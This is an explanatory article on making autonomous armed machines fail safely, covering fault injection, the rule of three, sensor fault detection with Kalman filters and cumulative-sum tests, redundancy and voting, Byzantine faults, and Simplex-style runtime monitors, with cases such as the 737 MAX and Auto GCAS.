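Engineers first run the boat normally to get a baseline. Then they choose a fault, decide where and when to introduce it, and run the same mission again. In a simulator, they might replace the camera's live picture with a frozen one. On a workbench, they can corrupt a number in the real computer's memory or unplug a cable. On the water, they can switch off a sensor with the gun unloaded. Each time, they record whether the boat detected the fault, how long it took, which state it reached, and whether it stayed there.

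Most programmes would need both simulation and tests at sea. Simulators allow thousands of runs but reproduce only what their programmers put in. Tests at sea include real waves and salt, but each one needs a crew and takes a day.

The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. Pereira and colleagues include, among the possible flaws in their fictional interceptor, a launch station that cuts power to the flight computer before the computer has finished making the missile safe. Engineers would miss this flaw if they cut the power before the abort begins or after it ends, so they have to cut it during the abort.

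Engineers can only inject faults they have thought of. Leveson and Thomas recount the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted these as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A test that fed the software a false leg signal in mid-descent would probably have exposed the problem. But the software requirements did not mention the false signals, so a tester working from them had no reason to try this.

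### How much does a clean record prove?

If the boat's gun lock works in 300 out of 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have occurred during the tests.

If the lock fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible failure rate, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent.

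A one per cent failure rate is high for a gun lock. Engineers would need about three million tests without a failure to show a rate below one in a million, the level that MIL-STD-882E generally calls "improbable". At ten minutes each, running day and night, those tests would take 57 years. This is a good practical reason to grade software by how carefully it was developed.

Even the 1 per cent figure holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred runs in the same bay during one calm week are closer to a single test repeated 300 times. If the lock fails only when salt has built up on a connector, none of those runs will reveal it. If every boat runs the same software, a flaw the tests missed will be in the whole fleet.

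An enemy makes the problem worse. The rule treats each use as a random draw from the conditions the engineers tested, but an enemy looks for conditions in which the boat fails and tries to create them. A weakness that appears in one situation in a thousand could then appear in every attack. Hall, an analyst on the US Joint Staff, warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive adversary. Hiring people to play the enemy in tests helps, but the real enemy may think of something they didn't.

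### Fallbacks that break without anyone noticing

A boat uses its engine every day, so someone soon notices when it breaks, but it may not need its emergency gun lock for years. If a wire in the lock corrodes, the boat still works normally, so the fault stays hidden until someone needs the lock.

Regular testing limits how long such a fault can last. Suppose the lock breaks about once in ten years and only a test reveals it. With one test a year, a break goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the lock is out of action about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4 per cent.

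But the test has to resemble the emergency. The aircraft that had battery failures in 2013 had valves and fans meant to remove the smoke from a failing battery. Leveson and Thomas explain that the battery failure also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not open. An inspector who tried the valves on a healthy aircraft would presumably have seen them work, because the problem appeared only when the battery failed.

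After a software update, the count of clean tests strictly goes back to zero, because the 300 tests were run on the old version. The new version might respond more slowly, or use the same memory as the lock. Engineers avoid some of the retesting by keeping the lock's software separate from everything else, as the Department of Defense guide recommends, so that they can argue that a change to the map display did not affect the lock. They can also rerun all the injected faults in a simulator after every change, provided that the simulator still matches the boat.

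The effects of retraining a classifier are harder to contain, because new examples can change its answers on old ones. The guide says that any learning after validation cancels that validation, and advises against letting the machine act on what it has learned until someone has checked it. It also notes that the forces now receive new software more often, so safety engineers have more versions to check.

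### Fewer people to check the tests

In the United States, the Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions. It has lost much of its staff since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists DOT&E's civilian posts by unit. They total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

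A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites the same report for a larger cut, from 126 posts to 30. That matches the "nearly 100" lost posts in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The starting figures evidently come from different counts, but by either count the office lost at least about two-thirds of its civilian posts.

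The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract.

These findings concern weapons in general, but a fast-moving drone programme could easily be among those that get less attention. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 for closer oversight of the Pentagon's faster route for buying new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office was also short of staff, with only three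 of its ten posts filled that month, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The Pentagon expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting head wrote that the office had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing. By the end of July 2026, that report and all earlier unclassified ones had disappeared from the office's website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes members of Congress demanding an explanation. Without the reports, people outside the Pentagon are less likely to learn that a weapon's fallback failed in a test.

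## How does a machine notice that a sensor or its software has failed?

The fallbacks in the patrol boat's table work only if the boat correctly identifies what has failed. If the camera freezes and nothing on board detects it, no fallback starts and the gun stays unlocked, however thoroughly engineers tested the lock. A machine can also mistakenly report a fault in a healthy sensor and give up a function it needed.

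### How sensors go wrong

Sensors fail in a handful of typical ways, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Fault | Example on the patrol boat | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | The radar stops sending data | A time limit on missing data |
| Stuck value | The compass reads 90 degrees while the boat turns | Comparison with the rudder or another compass |
| Bias | The compass always reads 5 degrees too high | Comparison with another compass |
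| Slow drift | The reported position moves half a metre further from the truth every second | Long-term comparison with a different kind of sensor |
| Noise | The speed reading jumps around the true value | A limit on how fast readings may change |
| Deception | A false signal produces a plausible but wrong position | Comparison with a sensor that the signal can't affect |

Even a loss of data can go unnoticed if nobody expects data at regular intervals. For example, the equipment that identifies an aircraft to friendly air defences can stop replying without the aircrew knowing.

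Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) argue in *UAV-SEAD* that a faulty sensor can look normal on its own, so software has to check the readings together. If a drone's altitude rises while its thrust falls, each reading may be plausible, but the combination makes no physical sense. They cite earlier work that found stuck values and drift particularly hard to detect. They collected logs from 1,396 real drone flights, over 52 hours in total, without adding any artificial faults. Even with complete recordings, their labels mark suspicious stretches of a flight rather than the exact moment a problem began.

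The same symptom can also have several causes. A blurred picture could come from a damaged lens or from fog. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, radars and laser scanners by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They also released 94 software routines that imitate such faults in recorded data. They point out that combining several sensors often hides a fault without identifying which sensor is faulty. The machine may then keep working well until a second sensor fails.

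### Limits and timers

The simplest checks reject impossible values. A range limit rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees, and a rate limit rejects a heading that swings from north to south in a hundredth of a second. Engineers can test such rules completely, which is an advantage in a weapon. But a compass stuck at 90 degrees passes both checks.

A rate limit also has to allow the fastest change the machine can really make. If the patrol boat can travel at 20 metres a second and receives a position once a second, the limit must allow changes of up to 20 metres between readings. A position error of 18 metres would therefore pass the check, even if the boat were tied to a pier.

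Engineers detect crashed software with a *watchdog timer*, a counter that runs separately from the main program. The program has to reset the counter regularly, perhaps every tenth of a second. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the electronics restart the computer or trigger a fallback. The watchdog can't detect a program that keeps running but calculates nonsense, because that program still resets the timer.

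Time limits can also detect sensors that stop sending data. PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones, stops using a satellite-navigation receiver that has sent nothing for two seconds. A camera that repeats its last picture would pass this kind of check because data keeps arriving. The Department of Defense guide suggests attaching a time stamp to the sensor data used in target selection, which would expose the old picture. That works only if the stamp records when the camera took the picture, since electronics that handle the image later could put a new time on an old one.

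### Voting

If a boat has two compasses and they disagree, its software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A third compass lets the software use the middle reading and treat a compass that stays far from the other two as faulty.

Suppose each of three compasses fails in 1 per cent of missions. If the failures are independent, at least two compasses fail in about 3 missions out of 10,000. But a lightning strike that magnetises the hull could shift all three by the same amount. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. If it happened in one mission in 1,000, it would be more than three times as likely as two or more independent failures, and voting would not detect it because the compasses would still agree. Three satellite receivers would also all follow the same false signal, so a mixture of different sensors is often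 better than three copies of one.

Voting also takes computing power. By default, PX4 runs one navigation filter, a program that combines the sensor readings into a single estimate of the drone's position and movement. According to its documentation, this protects against lost data but not against seriously inaccurate data. PX4 can instead run several filters at once, each with a different pairing of motion sensor and compass, and choose the one with the most consistent data. With three or more motion sensors, it can also use the middle value to find a bad one faster. Covering every pairing of four motion sensors and four compasses would take 16 filters, but the developers report acceptable performance with four filters on the processor they tested.

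### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A machine with only one sensor of a kind can still check it against physics. If the boat knows its last position, speed and heading, it can calculate where it should be a second later. Drones commonly do this with a Kalman filter, which repeats four steps:

1. Predict the next reading.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call this difference, *v*, the innovation.
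3. Calculate *S*, the variance that *v* should have if everything is working. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread.
4. Divide *v*² by *S* and compare the result with a threshold.

*S* combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. If the standard deviation along one axis is 3 metres for the boat's predicted position and 4 metres for its receiver, the variances add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so the expected standard deviation of the difference is 5 metres.

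Engineers choose the threshold according to how often a healthy sensor would exceed it by chance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains that the score follows a chi-square distribution if the filter's model is correct. For a single measured quantity, LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values* gives 6.635 as the threshold that a healthy sensor would exceed 1 per cent of the time. If the reading jumps to 18 metres from the prediction, the score is 18² ÷ 25 = 12.96. This is almost twice the threshold, so the filter rejects the reading that the rate limit let through.

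The test becomes weaker as the filter's uncertainty grows. After a long gap in satellite reception, the boat's predicted position might have a standard deviation of 20 metres. *S* would then be 416, and the same 18-metre difference would score only 0.78.

A wrong model can also make the filter reject a healthy sensor. PX4's documentation describes a drone flying up a slope at a constant height above the ground. Its rangefinder correctly measures that constant height, but the accelerometers show the drone climbing. The filter may reject the rangefinder, and if it has other sources of height, it marks the rangefinder as faulty after five seconds. PX4 also can't automatically detect false satellite data at start-up, because it has no earlier position to compare the data with.

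Slow drift is even harder to detect. Suppose the receiver's error grows by half a metre every second. Each time the filter accepts a reading, it moves its estimate towards that reading, and with the variances in this example it moves 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the way. The difference between prediction and reading therefore levels off at about 1.4 metres. Apart from ordinary noise, the score stays around 0.08, which is far too low to fail the test. After ten minutes the boat is 300 metres from where its software places it, perhaps outside the area where it may fire.

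Engineers can look for a pattern across many readings. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) includes a real flight test in which a sensor broke and began giving erratic readings. A moving average of the filter's innovations, the differences between predicted and measured values, stayed negligible until the failure and then grew. That fault was conspicuous, though, and a gradual drift changes the average much less.

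A *cumulative sum* test is more sensitive. For each reading, it takes the difference, measured in standard deviations, subtracts a chosen reference value, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), a paper about errors in satellite-based timekeeping, gives a formula for the delay before a steady shift triggers an alarm. If the shift is no larger than the reference value, the test never raises an alarm.

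The boat's drift produces a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations per reading. By that formula, a test with a reference value of 0.5 would never detect the drift. With a reference value of 0.2 and a limit of 5, the test would detect it after about 65 seconds, when the position was off by about 32 metres. But the lower value would cause more false alarms, because more ordinary noise would accumulate.

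A second sensor helps most when the fault in the first doesn't affect it. A false satellite signal doesn't affect accelerometers and gyroscopes, so their readings begin to conflict with the satellite receiver's. But *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of defences, describes an experiment in which the mismatch also grew when buildings reflected the signals or reception was weak. Motion sensors also drift, so when a mismatch grows slowly, they can't show on their own which source is wrong.

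Designers also have to decide which source of position the machine should follow when two sources keep disagreeing. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, a guide to another open-source autopilot, describes a filter that at first ignores suspicious satellite readings. If the disagreement lasts about seven seconds, the filter usually resets its own estimate to match the satellite position. This corrects the error if the filter was wrong but makes the estimate worse if the receiver was wrong. PX4 has an alternative setting, for places where satellite navigation may be lost indefinitely, that avoids such resets while other sources of position are available. A weapon likely to face jamming would probably need something closer to that setting.

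### False alarms and missed faults

A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. If the boat tests one position reading a second, it runs 36,000 tests on a ten-hour patrol. The last column of the table below gives the chance that the first reading with a 15-metre error passes the test, allowing for ordinary noise.

| Healthy readings rejected | Threshold | Smallest difference rejected | False alarms in ten hours | Chance of missing the error |
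|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 6.635 | 12.9 metres | 360 | 34 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10.828 | 16.5 metres | 36 | 61 per cent |
| 0.05 per cent | 12.116 | 17.4 metres | 18 | 68 per cent |

If every alarm locked the gun, the 1 per cent threshold would lock it once every 100 seconds on average, with nothing wrong.

A common way to avoid false alarms is to wait for several failed tests in a row. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) proposes labeling a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive warnings and "fault" after a larger number. It also proposes declaring no new faults while the filter's estimates are too uncertain.

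If the boat needed three consecutive failures at the 1 per cent threshold before raising an alarm, only about one patrol in 28 would have a false alarm. This assumes the errors are independent, but reflected signals can easily last for several seconds, so the real rate would be higher. The boat would also react more slowly, and at full speed it travels about 60 metres in three seconds.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false alarm rate is low. If the receiver failed in one patrol out of 100, the boat would have about 3.6 false alarms for every real one.

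ArduPilot's failsafe triggers when at least two of three warning measures, for compass, position and velocity, exceed a threshold that the user can set for one second or more. A higher threshold means a drone with a bad compass flies further away before the software reacts, but with a lower one, hard manoeuvring alone could make a healthy drone land. A weapon manoeuvres hardest when it is under attack or about to strike, which is also when a false alarm could do the most harm.

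### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner show what can happen when software acts on a single faulty sensor. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage. MCAS relied on only one of them, according to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020).

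In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. A presentation by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research organisation, puts the error at 21 degrees. The aircraft's MCAS software responded by pushing the nose down. The pilots corrected this with the electric trim switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people (Associated Press, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019). In March 2019 erroneous sensor data triggered MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, where 157 people died.

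A different crew had the same problem on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail) and landed safely, but the faulty sensor stayed on the aircraft. Boeing had intended all 737 MAX aircraft to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

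The sensor was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), and also found failures in training and maintenance. But comparing the two sensors would have exposed an error that size immediately. The revised software compares them and blocks MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing based this limit on the sensors' tolerances and the normal difference in airflow between the two sides. It also added a step that selects a middle value, to handle an oscillating false signal. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle rises too high.

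When two sensors disagree, the software can't tell which is wrong, so it stops using both for MCAS. This works on an airliner because pilots can fly the rest of the flight without MCAS, but a ship can't always do without its defensive gun.

### Healthy sensors, wrong answer

These checks may miss a mistake by the target classifier, which can label a fishing boat as an attacker even when the camera and computer work perfectly. A confident wrong label may produce no detectable fault, in which case the Department of Defense guide's rule about *detected* classification faults doesn't help.

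Most classifiers give each possible label a score, and the scores add up to 100 per cent. If engineers trained the boat's classifier on attack boats, fishing boats and yachts, the classifier has to divide the 100 per cent among those three labels even when the camera shows a floating container. It might give "attack boat" 97 per cent because the container looks even less like the other two.

Designers can require the classifier's confidence score to reach a minimum before the gun may fire. That helps only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often the classifier is right. Of 1,000 pictures labelled with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 should have the correct label. If only 700 do, three in ten of the labels accepted at that score are wrong, instead of the expected one in ten. Engineers can rescale the scores using pictures kept out of training. But if all those pictures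 were taken on clear days, the corrected scores may still be wrong in fog.

The guide recommends setting "confidence boundaries" for a learned model, rejecting predictions outside them, and passing the decision to a person. It warns that models may fail to make safe predictions after unknown shifts in their data. Such a shift can also make the confidence score unreliable, which would weaken the recommended check.

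### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have built detectors that estimate how much a new input resembles the training data, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. Some detectors use the classifier's final scores, and others use its internal calculations.

An input can be unfamiliar because the object is new, such as a type of boat that never appeared in training, or because the conditions are new, such as a known boat in fog. Researchers disagree about what a detector should do in the second case. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a "full-spectrum" approach, in which the system should still accept and correctly label known objects in changed conditions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors need to notice changed conditions because such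 changes can make a network unreliable. A weapon has to recognise an attacker in fog, but it should also notice when fog has made its labels untrustworthy.

Full-spectrum detection has performed poorly in tests. Researchers commonly set a detector to accept 95 per cent of pictures of known objects, then count how many unknown objects it also accepts. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested eight standard detectors on deliberately corrupted images. On average across five collections of unknown objects, they wrongly accepted between 77 and 85 per cent. The worst of the eight used the classifier's highest confidence score, the same number that a basic firing threshold would use.

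*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a harder mix of known and unknown objects. The known objects came from four altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the unknown objects came from the original. Existing detectors wrongly accepted 79 to 98 per cent of the unknown objects as known. The paper's own best method, which checks whether an object's parts fit together, still accepted 56 per cent.

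The changed conditions themselves are also hard to detect when the change is small. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors on pictures that differed only slightly from ImageNet. Most methods scored between 54 and 59 on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. They did better when the change was larger. A detector might therefore notice thick fog but miss light haze or a new paint scheme, and a small change can still cause a wrong label.

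These tests all used general image collections, so the percentages don't predict how often a military classifier would fail. A weapon with a narrow task and several kinds of sensor could do better, or worse if an enemy looks for images that fool it. Still, the results give designers good reason not to make such a detector the only safeguard against firing on a classifier's mistake.

### Declining to answer

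A classifier can *abstain*, or give no label, when it detects that its input is too unfamiliar or its confidence too low. Suppose the boat's classifier labels all 1,000 vessels it sees in a month and gets 40 wrong. With a confidence threshold, it might label only 800, get 8 wrong, and pass 200 to the operator. The error rate among its labels falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, but the operator has 200 more decisions to make, some of them possibly during an attack.

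Abstention removes only the errors that the software makes with low confidence. If five of the remaining eight errors have 99 per cent confidence, raising the threshold to 98 per cent would not remove any of those five. Waiting for several pictures to agree helps with a brief glare on the lens, but it helps less with a boat that looks wrong from every angle, because the software repeats the same mistake in successive pictures.

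Other sensors can catch some of these errors. If the classifier reports a speeding attack boat but the radar shows an object drifting at walking pace, the autonomous boat can detect the contradiction without knowing which sensor or program is wrong. Designers can also have the boat measure the conditions directly. A visibility sensor and a fixed rule could stop it from choosing its own targets when visibility falls below a kilometre. Engineers can test such a rule far more thoroughly than a neural network's judgement of what looks unfamiliar, but the rule covers only the conditions that someone thought to list.

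## After a failure, should the machine shut down or keep working?

After a machine detects a fault, it has to respond using hardware and software that may also be faulty. Designers therefore decide in advance whether each function should stop producing output or keep working. That decision largely determines how many onboard computers the machine needs.

### Two channels for silence, three for carrying on

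Engineers call each of the two computers in a fail-silent unit a channel. A comparator passes on the channels' answer if both give the same one and cuts the output if they differ, so it works without identifying which channel is wrong. A pair like this could control the firing circuit of the patrol boat's gun.

According to *SafeDSE* (2026), a paper on choosing safety architectures for computer systems, the pair needs separate hardware so that a random hardware fault in one channel does not affect the other. The two channels also need different designs so that they do not share a systematic fault, such as a programming mistake.

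A fail-operational unit needs at least three channels. A voter passes on whichever answer two or more channels give, so the output can continue when one channel is faulty. Alternatively, the unit can use two fail-silent pairs and switch to the second when the first goes silent.

Suppose each channel works throughout a mission with probability *r*, and the channels fail independently. The chance that exactly two of the three work is 3*r*²(1 − *r*), and the chance that all three work is *r*³. Adding these gives the reliability of two-out-of-three voting:

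3*r*² − 2*r*³

If *r* is 0.9, the result is 0.972, so voting cuts the failure rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. The table below compares the designs, also with *r* at 0.9, and assumes that the comparators, voters and switches never fail. The last column gives the worst case, in which all the faulty channels produce the same wrong answer.

| Design | Computers | Correct output | Wrong output, at worst |
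|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Fail-silent pair | 2 | 81 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Two-out-of-three voting | 3 | 97.2 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Two fail-silent pairs | 4 | About 96 per cent | About 1.2 per cent |

The fail-silent pair works less often than a single computer, because a fault in either channel stops its output. But it also gives a wrong answer only a tenth as often. That trade-off might suit a firing circuit, but it would be terrible for an aircraft's flight controls.

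Voting reduces reliability if *r* is below 0.5. At 0.4 the formula gives 0.352, because two bad channels are more likely than two good ones. Even a reliable computer's chance of surviving falls the longer it runs without repair. If faults arrive at a constant rate, *r* drops below 0.5 after about 69 per cent of a single channel's average life, and the three-channel unit lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single channel. Voting therefore suits a six-hour flight followed by maintenance much better than a sentry gun left alone for years.

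Redundancy also doesn't protect against a common-cause failure. Three copies of one program, given the same input, make the same mistake and all vote for the wrong answer. If the program has a bug that appears in one mission out of 50, extra computers can't raise the unit's reliability above 98 per cent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated computing remains vulnerable to such shared faults, and that they are common in components that learn. Three classifiers trained on the same photographs will probably misidentify the same boats. Three programs written by separate teams are a better defence, provided the teams don't all misread the specification in the same way.

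### When a faulty part tells different stories

A simple vote can fail when receivers get different answers from the same faulty channel, which engineers call a *Byzantine fault*. For example, a weak electrical signal can fall between the levels for 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads it as 0 and another as 1.

Suppose three computers, A, B and C, have to agree on whether to lock a gun. A is faulty and sends "lock" to B but "don't lock" to C. B checks with C, which correctly reports that A sent it "don't lock". B can detect that something is wrong, but it would have received the same messages if A were working and C were misreporting, so it can't determine which of them to ignore.

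A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each pass on what A sent them, so all three end up with the same set of reports and follow the majority. If A is working correctly and C is faulty, B and D still have two matching reports against C's one. In general, tolerating *f* faults of this kind takes 3*f* + 1 computers. Three can be enough for one fault if every message carries a digital signature that a faulty computer can't forge, because B could then verify what A had sent to C.

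### A complex controller and a simple one

Since copies share their design mistakes, engineers also use a *runtime monitor*, a simple, separately checked program that tracks what a complex one does and can override it. The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

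The backup can do less than the main software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority. The patrol boat's main software might be able to weave between moored yachts, while the backup can only slow down and stay clear of them. The main software keeps control only while the monitor allows it.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that waits for the machine to break a limit will therefore act too late.

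*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. The monitor simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. The machine is safe if the simulated path stays within every limit and, within a set time, reaches a condition the backup can maintain indefinitely.

Suppose the patrol boat must stay inside a marked area and its backup can reduce speed by 1 metre per second every second. At 20 metres a second, the boat needs 200 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over at least that far from the boundary. If the monitor checks only twice a second, it needs another 10 metres. At half the speed, the boat needs only 50 metres to stop, so the main software can take it much closer to the boundary.

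According to Hobbs and colleagues, checking the monitor doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the check when the main controller changes. This helps if a weapon's makers update its software every few weeks. But the guarantee depends on how well the simulation matches the real machine. If waves or a heavy load lengthen the boat's stopping distance to 250 metres, the monitor will switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

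Aviation has a standard for this arrangement. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, lets developers assure a complex function's safety while it runs instead of proving it safe during design. It also covers off-the-shelf functions whose makers didn't follow traditional aerospace standards. The Department of Defense guide cites the 2017 version as one way to build a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or a predictable program reviews the autonomous software's planned actions and can intervene.

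The main limitation of a monitor on a weapon is that it can check only what it can measure. It can check whether the gun points at the harbour, whether the boat has left its area, or whether the mission time has run out, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a vessel is hostile. If the classifier misclassifies a fast-moving fishing boat inside the permitted area as an attacker, a monitor with only these rules will let the gun fire.

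### Fighters that pull themselves up

The most convincing working example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on American fighter aircraft. Here the pilot fills the role of the complex controller. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its performance and a stored terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when that path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground.

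Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly 9 G. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over during the third shout and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business credited the Auto GCAS collision-avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will soon install it on its F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated company web page, gives the same two numbers, so the count may be out of date. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the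 F-22 and Lockheed Martin only one, apparently because of differences in the data available and in the software versions.

Even the lower counts are good evidence that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft from its main controller. They don't give a success rate, because that also depends on how many dives there were in which the system should have acted and didn't. The US Navy is evidently persuaded by the record, since it is about to start fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

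The designers at first let the pilot override the system at any time. In tests, a 0.3-second push in the wrong direction led to the loss of hundreds of feet of altitude, as test-team member Mark Skoog explains in an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The system in service still has an override. Air Combat Command also lists a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots who fly low on purpose would probably switch off a system that activated more often.

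Auto GCAS can also share a fault with the rest of the aircraft. On the F-35 it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL, the laboratory that helped develop it. If the aircraft's estimated position were wrong by a kilometre, Auto GCAS would check the wrong terrain. The recovery manoeuvre needs working engines and control surfaces, so the system is much better at preventing crashes caused by the pilot than crashes caused by damage to the aircraft.

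When an aircraft is about to hit a hillside, pulling up is almost always the right response. A gun has no similarly safe default, since either firing or holding fire may lead to someone's death.

### Monitors for software that learns

Recent research applies the same idea to controllers that engineers train rather than program line by line. Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails avoids an abrupt handover by mixing the pilot's command with the backup's. The pilot's command passes through unchanged when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the backup's share rises smoothly as the aircraft approaches one, up to 100 per cent if necessary.

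Five flights covered fourteen test scenarios, with limits on altitude, location and G-forces. Guardrails kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human flew the aircraft each time, so the flights didn't test the monitor on an AI pilot, although a human trying to defeat it is arguably a harder test.

A monitor can also restrict a good controller too much. The main controller may enter only the region from which the backup is proven able to recover, and a cautious proof makes that region small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the region for mobile robots by preparing several backups and choosing between them according to the situation. Their design stayed safe when they injected faults, and it shielded a controller that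 had learned by copying examples.

Some researchers use a second neural network, called a neural certificate, to judge which states are safe, but this network can be wrong too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that overriding a controller based on an unverified certificate does not guarantee safety, and proposes checking the certificate while the system runs. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the architecture from steering to perception, pairing learned software with simpler safety software and letting the two exchange information. This is closer to what a weapon's target classifier needs than another altitude monitor.

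A 2026 crash shows why new control software needs a backup, and how a backup might fail. On 6 April a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is building for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight. Flights resumed in May after safety reviews and software changes. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president says the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. A simple, proven autopilot might have saved the aircraft, but only if it didn't use the same wrong figure for the weight and had enough height left to recover.

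### Silence the weapon, keep the machine moving

An armed machine can keep moving, sensing and reporting after a failure while its weapon goes silent.

American guidance took a while to address this. The Navy briefing *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2015) listed "fail safe autonomy" as a critical gap. Demmick argued that human operators naturally notice when something is wrong and react to it, so an autonomous machine would have to do both itself.

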